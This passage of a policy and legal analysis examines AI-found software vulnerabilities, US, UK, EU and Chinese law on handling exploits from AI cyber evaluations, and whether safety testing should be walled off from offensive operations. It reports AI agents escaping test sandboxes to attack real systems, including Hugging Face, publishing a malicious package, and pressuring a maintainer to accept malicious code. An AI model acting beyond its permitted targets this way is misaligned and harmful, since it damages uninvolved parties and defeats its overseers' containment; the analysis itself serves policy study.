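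Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings by this route, which left about 4,100 confirmed findings it had not reported this way. Other people had already reported some of those, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. A stock of unreported bugs like this would be valuable to a thief or an intelligence agency, and employees of several companies can see parts of it.

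Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has partly answered the second complaint by publishing a hash of each finding in its ledger. A hash is a short code computed from the details of a finding that does not reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the finding, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the details have not changed. The hash can show that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not who else received it.

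VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, calling 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings a staggering failure. The security company counted 217 findings marked as fixed in the public ledger, but the dashboard shows 629, and neither page explains the difference. Comparing fixes with all findings is unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, but progress is slow even by Anthropic's count.

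VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This is some evidence that the findings are less dangerous than the launch publicity suggested, but it is not evidence about the flaws that are still secret.

Firefox did much better than most projects at fixing vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed all 271 vulnerabilities it attributed to Mythos Preview in a single release, 180 of them rated high severity. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Few open-source projects have that many people, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow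 down.

At curl, the findings were mostly trivial. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reported that a Mythos scan in the spring had found just one vulnerability. Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 problems in November. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Eleven of the 45 were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. He considered the reports good but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

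A count of AI-found vulnerabilities is therefore a poor measure of how many useful techniques exist. A law that treated every candidate vulnerability as an offensive technique would cover tens of thousands of items, many of them harmless, and could slow the reports that lead to repairs.

### When the ability lies in the model

If a model can produce a new exploit whenever someone asks, restricting the old ones may achieve little. Mythos Preview is a good example. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A ban on using test transcripts as training data would not have stopped it from gaining that skill. Cheng and colleagues were most concerned that the model could combine its findings into complete attacks, and this was a main reason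 Anthropic limited its release.

Some security specialists think the model matters less than the system around it. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models recovered much of the analysis behind the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. Fort works for AISLE, which sells such a system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* replies that the small models were given detailed hints, including which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Recognising a flaw under those conditions is much easier than finding it in a large program.

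The reply weakens Fort's claim about the models, but his experiment still suggests that a description of a vulnerability can make up for a good deal of missing ability. If so, specific techniques are most valuable to people who lack access to the strongest models, and a rule about transferring techniques still protects against those people.

The rule achieves less when a model can reliably repeat the work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, someone who has the model but not the exploit needs 1/p attempts on average. Receiving a finished exploit therefore saves about 100 attempts when p is 1%, but only two when p is 50%. As models improve, the advantage of receiving a particular exploit shrinks, and access to the model becomes more important.

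Keeping a flaw secret may delay its exploitation, but it gives no lasting control over who can exploit it, because other people may find the same flaw. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger and warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. Some duplicates may be repeated findings by Anthropic's own models, so the count doesn't reliably measure rediscovery by others. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in curl, so Anthropic's models are not the only ones that can search widely used software for flaws.

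Repair has a similar limit. AISLE says it found three more vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system after Anthropic had finished its scan and repairs. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, however, Firefox's chief technology officer believes defects are finite and defenders can eventually find them all. He may be right about a stable program with many engineers, but developers keep adding new code, and most projects cannot repair flaws at Mozilla's pace.

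The US government has already restricted access to a model rather than a technique. Axios reports that in June 2026 the government shut down access to Mythos 5, then allowed Anthropic to restore it for a limited group of approved organisations. Such an order stops people from making new exploits with that model, but it does not affect exploits they have already made, copies of an agent set-up that works with other models, or a rival model of similar ability. A rule that covers only exploits would still let the recipient use the model to make new ones.

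## What existing law permits and forbids

Suppose a cyber evaluation produces a working exploit for a widely used web browser. The tester ran the model against its own copy of the browser, so nobody broke into anything, and the browser's maker doesn't yet know about the flaw. The tester could tell the maker, use the exploit on a stranger's system, send it to a partner abroad, sell it to a broker or give it to its own government.

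US and UK law hardly limits testers who hand an exploit to their own government, although a US information-sharing law can restrict what the government does with it. Chinese law compels some handovers. The law restricts break-ins and exports less than readers might expect. Computer-crime law depends heavily on a person's intent, which makes it hard to apply when an AI agent chose the target, and export rules leave many transfers unrestricted.

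### Telling the maker

No general US or UK law requires or forbids a private tester to report a flaw to the maker. The tester may also decide how long to wait before publishing, unless it has committed to a waiting period in a contract or a disclosure policy such as Anthropic's. Computer-crime law matters only if the tester found or checked the flaw on someone else's machine without permission. A report to a foreign maker counts as an export of technical information, but the main export rules exempt it.

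From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to notify government authorities when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their products. They must send a first warning within 24 hours. An exploit that has only been run in a laboratory does not trigger this duty.

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, go much further. A provider in China has two days to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The ministry shares the reports with the national emergency response centre and a notification centre under the police. If a tester reports a flaw to a Chinese provider, the authorities are therefore likely to learn of it within days, probably before there is a patch.

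The same rules encourage researchers in China to report vulnerabilities to a product's maker but forbid them to share undisclosed ones with anyone else abroad. A Chinese evaluator that found a flaw in an American browser could report it to the browser's maker but could not lawfully share the details with AISI.

### Using the exploit on a stranger's system

The law is clearest when a person deliberately breaks into another organisation's systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA, 18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The Act applies to almost any computer on the internet, including those abroad whose use affects American commerce. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000. Intentionally causing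 damage can carry up to ten years. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown vulnerability to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime.

Testing a system for research still requires its owner's permission. Simon Blanchette pointed out in an opinion article on the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI could authorise a test of its own environment but not of Hugging Face's.

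Under US Department of Justice policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows "good-faith security research". The researcher must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to make that kind of product or its users safer. When the department announced the policy in 2022, it warned that claiming to do research was "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith.

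A tester who tried the browser exploit on a stranger's computer would probably not qualify, because the purpose would be to measure a model rather than to fix the stranger's system. Passing the results to an intelligence agency for its own use would further weaken the tester's claim. The policy guides only federal prosecutors. It gives defendants no enforceable right and does not prevent the computer's owner from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law.

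The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. It rises to ten years for impairing a computer's operation, to 14 for causing or risking serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, and to life in the worst cases. The Act applies if either the accused or the target computer was in the UK, so a tester in London can commit an offence against a server in California.

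Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence to people who find and report vulnerabilities, if they comply with certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records a committee debate in February in which the opposition proposed a compulsory review of whether a defence was necessary.

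The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* reports that the government then included reform of the Act in its National Security Bill. In May Jen Ellis, a consultant who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. In August 2026 the Act still contained no such defence. The defence Jarvis described concerns finding and reporting flaws, so it would be of little use to a tester whose agent attacked strangers' systems to complete an exercise.

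### When nobody told the agent to attack

No evidence suggests that a person chose the real targets in the 2026 containment failures. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the CFAA would ordinarily prohibit a human from doing what OpenAI's agents did, but considers its application uncertain here because no individual directed them. By early August, no court had decided how to assess intent in such a case.

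Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could still be liable under a provision of the CFAA that covers recklessness. On their theory, a company could be disregarding a known risk if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software and leaves it some connection to the outside.

This theory has a gap because the provision requires more than recklessness. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, and carelessness about the sandbox doesn't establish that.

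Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI and how its case differed from the Morris worm, which he called another experiment that escaped the lab. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. That requirement makes the difference between the cases important, because Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI wanted its agents to attack practice targets and tried but failed to keep them away from everything else.

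Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 case in which Porsche's remote software update caused unintended damage to a customer's car. The court found that the customer had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche had chosen to send the update to its customers' cars, and the ruling only allowed the claim to proceed.

Some of the 2026 cases would be harder to prosecute than others. Anthropic and Irregular believed Irregular's machines were offline, so it would be very hard to show they intended to reach a real company. AISI knew its agents could reach real systems, and it began its test four days after OpenAI had announced the attack on Hugging Face. That makes a charge of carelessness easier to support. But AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, which is evidence that it did not intend them to attack others.

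An operator would be in a much weaker legal position if it learned that an agent was inside a third party's system and let the run continue, because it would then be doing so knowingly. Deliberately avoiding finding out might not protect it either, because American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. AISI and Anthropic both stopped their tests promptly.

The Justice Department's charging policy makes prosecution for an uninstructed attack even less likely, because prosecutors may not charge a person with unauthorised access unless that person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In June 2026, however, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directing the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer".

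This order applies to access that is already illegal and does not alter the elements of the offence, though it can make prosecutors more interested in such cases. Cohen and colleagues think the order and the incidents together create legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier, but that seems too strong.

The British Act deals more directly with people who act through machines. Its offence of impairing a computer covers "causing an act to be done", and recklessness about the impairment is enough. The offence of unauthorised access does not require the accused to have had a particular computer in mind, so an operator could not escape liability just because the agent chose the target. But both offences require the accused to know that the act or access was unauthorised. An operator that honestly believed its agent would stay within the exercise would therefore have a strong defence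 in Britain too.

Victims can also sue for damages under the CFAA, but only for a violation of the Act, so they face the same problem with intent. They also have to show one of several kinds of harm. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems. Damage to ten or more computers can raise the criminal penalty, but it isn't enough by itself for a civil claim. The owners would need to show another kind of harm, most likely losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating and restoring their systems. The CFAA also bars claims for the negligent design of software, which a developer might cite against a victim who complained only of a badly built model or sandbox.

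An ordinary negligence claim does not require proof of intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts expect most civil cases to take this form. The victim would have to prove that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. A company that left a test machine online by mistake in 2027 would find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

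Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it. They say this can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. But if the record shows that the company identified a danger and accepted it with weak containment, it is also good evidence that the company knew about the danger. The record would also be useful to an environment auditor.

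### Sending it to a partner abroad

Most Western export rules on hacking tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. It is not a treaty, and it binds companies only through the national laws that put it into effect.

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added export controls relating to "intrusion software". This means software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or modify data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. The controls cover systems and software specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

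The browser exploit itself probably falls outside these controls, but a detailed explanation of how to build it may count as controlled technology. An agent set-up designed to produce exploits fits the description of software that generates intrusion software better than any single exploit does. A general-purpose AI model probably does not fit that description, even if it is very good at producing exploits, because its developer did not specially design it for that purpose.

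Security researchers objected that the controls would obstruct ordinary repair work, so in 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or co-ordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The exemption therefore depends on the purpose of the exchange. Under it, a tester could send a technical explanation to a foreign browser maker but could not send the same explanation to a foreign company that wanted to build attacks.

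The US Commerce Department put the controls into effect in 2022. Exporters need a licence to send a controlled item anywhere except Canada, unless an exception applies. The main exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, covers most exports to friendly countries. It excludes embargoed countries and restricts exports to governments in a longer list of countries. For private recipients in countries such as China and Russia, it is limited mainly to disclosure, incident response and exports to certain favoured customers.

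The exception is also unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorization. An American tester could normally use the exception to send a controlled tool to AISI for defensive research, but would need a licence or another exception if it knew that GCHQ wanted the tool to break into foreign networks. The tester could give the tool to the US National Security Agency (NSA) for that purpose without an export licence, because nothing would leave the country.

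Even within the United States, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague generally counts as an export to that person's country, though the cybersecurity exception covers much of this. The Commerce Department's rules mostly do not cover information that is freely available to the public, so a tester might need permission to send a technical report to one foreign company but not to post it for everyone. Publication may well be more dangerous, but export control is a poor way to regulate it. Separate State Department rules can apply to items designed for military or intelligence work.

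EU Regulation 2021/821 contains the Wassenaar controls and the exemptions for disclosure and incident response. It applies when an item leaves the EU, and most transfers between member states need no licence. Unlisted items specially designed for covert surveillance of people also need an export licence if the authorities warn the exporter that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a use, it must inform the authorities. This rule could cover spyware built around the browser exploit, but probably not a general tool for testing servers. UK export law has similar controls on intrusion tools.

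Just Security explains that a criminal export-control offence may require proof that the accused acted "willfully", meaning they knew the conduct was unlawful. The US Commerce Department can impose civil penalties without this proof. A research institute that sent a controlled tool abroad out of ignorance would therefore be more likely to face a civil penalty than a prosecution.

### Selling it to a broker

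Brokers buy exploits and resell them, often to governments. No general American law prohibits selling an exploit to a domestic broker. The CFAA prohibits trafficking in passwords "or similar information" that gives access to a computer, but the seller must intend to defraud, and it isn't clear that an exploit is similar enough to a password. A seller who joined a buyer's plan to break into particular systems could be guilty of conspiracy, but one who knew nothing of the buyer's customers would be much harder to convict.

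British law is stricter. The Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used to commit, or help commit, a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want that result. A tester who sold the browser exploit to a broker known for supplying criminals would be at serious legal risk. If the broker sold only to agencies acting under warrants, the agencies' use of the exploit would not be a crime, so the tester's sale would probably be lawful.

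Selling an exploit to a foreign broker makes export controls and sanctions relevant. The exploit itself may fall outside the export controls on intrusion software, but sellers often supply explanations and supporting tools with it, and these may be covered. Sanctions law also prohibits a US seller from dealing with any person or company under American sanctions, whatever the product.

Trade secret law may be an easier basis for prosecution than hacking law. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor's cyber business, pleaded guilty in an American court to stealing trade secrets. He had sold his employer's exploit components to a Russian broker. An employee who sold an exploit from a company's cyber evaluation could face the same charge. But trade secret law protects the company's property, not the people whose browsers are vulnerable, so it would not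 stop the company itself from selling the exploit.

### Giving it to the government

A private tester in the US or the UK needs no licence to give an exploit to its own government. In the US, however, how the tester provides it can affect what the government is allowed to do next.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" with federal agencies. These include vulnerabilities and methods of exploiting them. Agencies may use what they receive under the Act only for certain purposes, mainly protecting computer systems, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, and responding to threats to life and some serious crimes. A tester that shared the browser exploit this way could object if an agency used it to spy on a foreign ministry.

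American law barely limits a domestic handover. This restriction is the main exception, but it is a small one because it covers only information shared under the Act. An agency can avoid it by buying the exploit or obtaining it through a research contract. An agency could also argue that breaking into a hacker's server protects American systems. The Act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, so whether it protects a particular handover may depend on the date.

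Trump's June order created another route by telling the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to co-ordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. These tasks are defensive, but the order does not bar the NSA from keeping a vulnerability for intelligence work. Whether the 2015 Act does so would depend on how companies submit their findings.

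The order also makes the NSA an evaluator. The agency's director decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified testing process that the NSA helps to develop. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. If the NSA's own tests produced an exploit, an intelligence agency would already have it without any company having to hand it over.

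British law is more permissive. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows anyone to disclose information to an intelligence service for the purposes of its work without breaching a duty of confidence or most other restrictions. Data-protection and surveillance legislation still impose some limits, but these would rarely affect a technical description of a browser flaw. The section also allows a service to use information it obtained for one of its functions to carry out its others.

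If AISI gave an exploit to the National Cyber Security Centre to help with repair, section 19 would permit GCHQ, the centre's parent body, to use the exploit for intelligence. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, but keeping the two purposes separate would depend on GCHQ's policies and the equities process.

The British offence of supplying hacking tools also does not cover giving them to an agency that acts under a valid warrant. The offence requires the supplier to believe that someone is likely to use the tool to commit a crime, and such an agency does not commit one.

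### Equities review

A government that holds an undisclosed vulnerability must decide whether to tell the product's maker about it or keep it secret for later use. The US decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. The process covers vulnerabilities that are newly discovered and not publicly known. Representatives of about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA, weigh the risk to users against the value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and also consider the effects on companies and foreign relations. The NSA runs the secretariat. If the members cannot agree, they vote. Each year they reconsider the vulnerabilities they have kept secret.

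This process does not cover a private tester that keeps the browser exploit to itself. If the tester gives the exploit to the NSA, the vulnerability should normally go to the review board. Under the charter, however, agreements with private companies or foreign partners, including non-disclosure agreements, can restrict the government from disclosing vulnerabilities, so a broker can sell an exploit on terms that keep the flaw unrepaired.

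CAISI's position is less obvious. The charter exempts vulnerabilities found in open, unclassified, federally sponsored research, although the researchers must notify the secretariat. The exemption makes sense if they plan to tell the maker, since a long review would only delay the repair. But the intelligence and military members also learn from the notice that the flaw exists. If a CAISI test found the browser flaw, the charter would neither require nor forbid CAISI to hand over the exploit.

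In 2018, GCHQ published the British process for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities or keep them secret. It presumes that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each vulnerability first, and harder cases go to a board and then to an oversight committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre. GCHQ reviews the vulnerabilities it keeps at least once a year, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who supervises the use of surveillance powers, oversees the process. The process excludes vulnerabilities that a partner has already put through a similar review before sharing them. An American decision to keep a flaw secret could therefore apply in Britain without a separate British decision.

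Both processes are policies, and a government could change either without new legislation. They also apply only to the choice between keeping a vulnerability secret and disclosing it. A decision to keep it does not authorise anyone to use it, and a decision to disclose it does not require an agency to delete the exploit, which still works on unpatched machines. Neither process covers the agent set-up or model that found the flaw.

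| Route | Main rule in the US | Main rule in the UK | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the maker | No general duty; export exemption for disclosure | No general duty; similar exemption | The tester can stay silent |
| Use it on a stranger's system | CFAA: crime if the access is intentional | Computer Misuse Act: crime if the person knows the access is unauthorised | Attacks that an agent carries out without instructions |
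| Send it abroad | Commerce Department licence or exception for controlled items | Licence for controlled items | The exploit itself, and publication |
| Sell it to a broker | No general ban on domestic sales | Crime if the seller believes criminal use is likely | Resale to authorised agencies |
| Give it to the government | Limited purposes if shared under the 2015 Act | Disclosure to intelligence services expressly allowed | Later use for intelligence or military work |

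### Who may use it in real operations

A government agency that receives an exploit still needs legal authority to use it. In the US, military cyber operations come under Title 10 of the U.S. Code and intelligence operations under Title 50. Police and the FBI usually need a warrant to search a computer remotely. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not prohibit lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by US intelligence agencies or by federal, state and local law enforcement. This exception does not mention the armed forces, which must rely on their own powers, and it does not cover foreign agencies.

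In Britain, GCHQ, the other intelligence services and some police bodies can obtain "equipment interference" warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, normally with approval from an independent judicial commissioner. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence jointly run the National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive operations. The Computer Misuse Act does not override other legislation that authorises such conduct. A country's own authorisation does not make an operation lawful in the country where the target is.

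AISI and CAISI are not intelligence, military or law-enforcement bodies. Their connection with government does not entitle them to use an exploit on a stranger's computer, even if they believe the stranger is a criminal.

Private companies already do a good deal of offensive cyber work for the US government. *From Chaos to Capability*, by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, draws on an October 2025 meeting of thirty experts from government, industry, academia and venture capital. It describes three kinds of private support: supplying tools, training and infrastructure; breaking into systems and passing the access to the government; and sometimes carrying out disruptive operations directly. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, had a budget of about $161 million for "cyber weapon payloads" in the year to September 2025, and an estimated $99 million for the following year.

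Supplying tools has the firmest legal basis, because the agency carries out the operation. Some contractors sell complete "black-box" products that may not reveal how they get into the target. An agency could therefore use a technique from safety testing without knowing where it came from, and a rule against using such techniques would be hard to enforce unless sellers had to record the origin of their exploits.

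Breaking into computers on the government's behalf is riskier for a company. The CFAA's exception covers the activity "of" an agency and does not mention contractors. A firm working under an agency's lawful instructions has a good argument that its work is part of the agency's activity, but that argument is weak for a firm that breaks in on its own initiative and then offers the access for sale. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus say that companies would need more oversight and assurances about liability before carrying out disruption on a larger scale, which suggests that the industry does not consider the exception sufficient. British law is clearer, because an equipment interference warrant can cover people the agency requires to help.

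Companies can disrupt attackers without breaking into any systems, by closing accounts on their own services or asking a court to act. In May 2025 Microsoft brought a civil case against 2,300 domains that criminals were using to spread LummaC2, a program that steals information. The court directed internet registries and hosting companies in the US to help shut the domains down or transfer them to Microsoft. Microsoft did not need an exploit or an exemption from the CFAA, but a court order takes days and doesn't reach systems outside the court's jurisdiction.

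### What contracts can add

A contract can forbid a transfer that statutes allow. A developer could require an evaluator to report every vulnerability to the maker, delete the exploit after the repair, and get permission before passing anything to a third party. It could set similar terms for a government institute. Trump's June order allows for this, since it makes government access to a covered model subject to "appropriate" requirements on use, nondisclosure, and security. The order does not specify those requirements, so a developer that wants to rule out offensive use would have to negotiate a ban.

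The government's rights to use a contractor's software depend partly on who paid for its development. Under standard US defence procurement clauses, the government generally receives unlimited rights in software developed entirely at public expense. If both sides paid, the government can normally use the software for any government purpose, which could include an offensive operation. A contractor that built an agent set-up for a publicly funded evaluation might therefore have no contractual right to object if another agency used it to attack real targets, unless the contractor had agreed a specific restriction with the government before starting the work.

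A breach of contract is also much less serious than a crime. The victim can usually claim damages or cut off access to the model, but neither remedy recovers an exploit that someone has copied. The Justice Department will not normally prosecute someone for exceeding authorised access merely because they broke a contract or terms of service. A contract binds only its parties, so an agency that obtained the exploit from a broker might owe the original tester nothing. In Britain, a confidentiality clause wouldn't generally prevent the evaluator from giving the exploit to an intelligence service, because the 2008 Act overrides duties of confidence. A clause between AISI and a developer could still restrict what AISI does with the exploit, but GCHQ would not be a party to it.

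## Who should hold offensive techniques, and on what conditions

Existing law leaves a tester in the US or the UK largely free to hand an exploit to its own government. A barrier between safety testing and offensive operations would therefore need a new rule, whether in a statute, a government policy or a contract. The argument for one has three premises:

1. Cyber evaluations produce techniques that work against real systems.
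2. Developers give testers unrestricted models, and the public tolerates the risks of testing, because the tests are meant to make AI safer.
3. Testers who supplied operations would have a reason to leave flaws unrepaired, and they would lose trust that they need for their work.

If all three are true, the transfer of techniques from testing to operations needs a rule, which could be a ban or a set of conditions.

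### Whether the techniques are worth guarding

The zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found during testing show that an evaluation can produce usable attacks. Searching real software with a similar model produces many more. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers and held another 827 confirmed flaws it had not yet reported.

Defenders need exploits too, because an exploit can show how serious a flaw is. Mythos Preview built one for wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website, and the flaw is now patched. A maintainer who receives a warning without a demonstration may give it low priority. A rule that kept every exploit inside the laboratory would therefore slow repairs.

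This is a good reason not to ban sharing exploits, but a rule could still limit what recipients do with them. The wolfSSL maintainers need the exploit to fix their own library, whereas a military unit would use it to break into someone else's computer.

DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus doubt the value of exploits from tests for a different reason. Several experts at their roundtable said that stolen passwords and human error often get an attacker the same result as a zero-day, at minimal cost. The 2026 incidents support this view, since the models in Irregular's environments mostly got in by basic means. The most useful product of a test for an intelligence agency may therefore be the agent set-up, which could look for such openings on thousands of machines at once.

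Spies already use agentic tools for penetration testing, which normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Jones (2026), in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*, reports that researchers have tracked growing use of Artex and similar frameworks to automate attacks. A barrier that covered only vulnerabilities and exploits would not cover such tools.

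### What testers received access for

Developers grant much of this access for safety reasons. Anthropic presents Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders, and developers that let AISI test their models expect it to look for dangers.

People harmed by a failed test did not consent to it. In one case, AISI's agent pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer may forgive the institute because its work is meant to protect the public, but the institute would find it harder to ask for forgiveness if it also supplied attack tools.

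One objection is that the parties can agree to a new purpose. Anthropic reportedly helps the NSA use Mythos in offensive operations, so a developer may be willing to let its own government use its model in attacks. But the developer can't consent for the company whose product contains the flaw, or for that product's users.

States have sources of offensive tools other than safety testing. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a UK intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools or services. An agency that received nothing from safety tests would still have its own researchers and usual suppliers, so a barrier between safety testing and operational use would do little to reduce state hacking, and its supporters should not promise that it would. It could still keep the people who test AI models from becoming suppliers.

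### What operational use would cost

An agency that uses an exploit benefits for as long as the flaw stays open. A tester that supplies the agency, or depends on it for money, has the same interest. Ordinary delays can keep the flaw open even if nobody decides to keep it secret. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and a finding may wait much longer before anyone reports it. A tester with an operational customer would have less reason to hire people to clear the backlog of unreported findings.

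Even if an equities review makes the decision under the current system, the tester still decides how quickly to check a finding and whom to tell first. The review can only consider flaws that reach it.

The effect on trust would depend on whose trust the tester needs. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus expect large American technology companies to oppose private hacking operations, because their customers need to believe their products are safe. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft are launch partners in Project Glasswing, whose members use Mythos Preview to search their own code. These companies would have good reason to object if an intelligence agency received the results to use in attacks.

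AI developers may be more tolerant. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make their models available on classified systems. Developers have kept submitting models for safety tests since then, so they seem able to accept their own government as both a user and a tester of their models. Software makers and foreign partners are more likely to withdraw, though this is a prediction.

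### How long an advantage lasts

A barrier might also make a country lose its lead for little benefit if rivals catch up within months. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that, by most assessments, China will have such models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already.

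American rivals caught up sooner. Meserole notes that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved one of AISI's cyber ranges by 30 April, the same month Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths.

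OpenAI can still restrict or withdraw access to those models. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and CSIS notes that such models have either no safeguards or ones that users can easily remove. Neither forecast measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones in hacking. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in persuading organisations to act quickly. The date when anyone could run a model like Mythos is therefore uncertain, but it would be rash to plan on a lead of several years.

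A short lead makes an agency keener to use a technique immediately. It also makes secrecy more dangerous, because other people are more likely to find the same flaw. Suppose an agency keeps 100 flaws secret, and each month there is a probability r that someone else finds any particular one. After m months, the expected number that others have found is

100 × (1 − (1 − r)^m).

If r is 1%, others will have found about 11 of the flaws after a year. If better models raise r to 10%, others will have found about 72, which is most of them. These rates are invented, but they show why a yearly review of secret vulnerabilities may come too late.

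Rivals' progress is therefore a better argument for fixing vulnerabilities quickly than for transferring offensive techniques without restrictions. It also doesn't justify ending protection of the strongest models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a July 2025 roundtable where many participants thought a stolen model could still help a competitor that seemed close behind.

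### Access for vetted defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI want to give trusted defenders their strongest tools before attackers have anything similar. Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations, and in June Anthropic announced roughly 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to 9to5Mac (2026), the Financial Times reported that Samsung and NATO were among the new members.

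OpenAI has two programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Meserole says programmes such as Trusted Access help approved security specialists find and fix flaws faster. CSIS also supports trusted access, provided defenders have a way to decide which flaws matter most and get them fixed.

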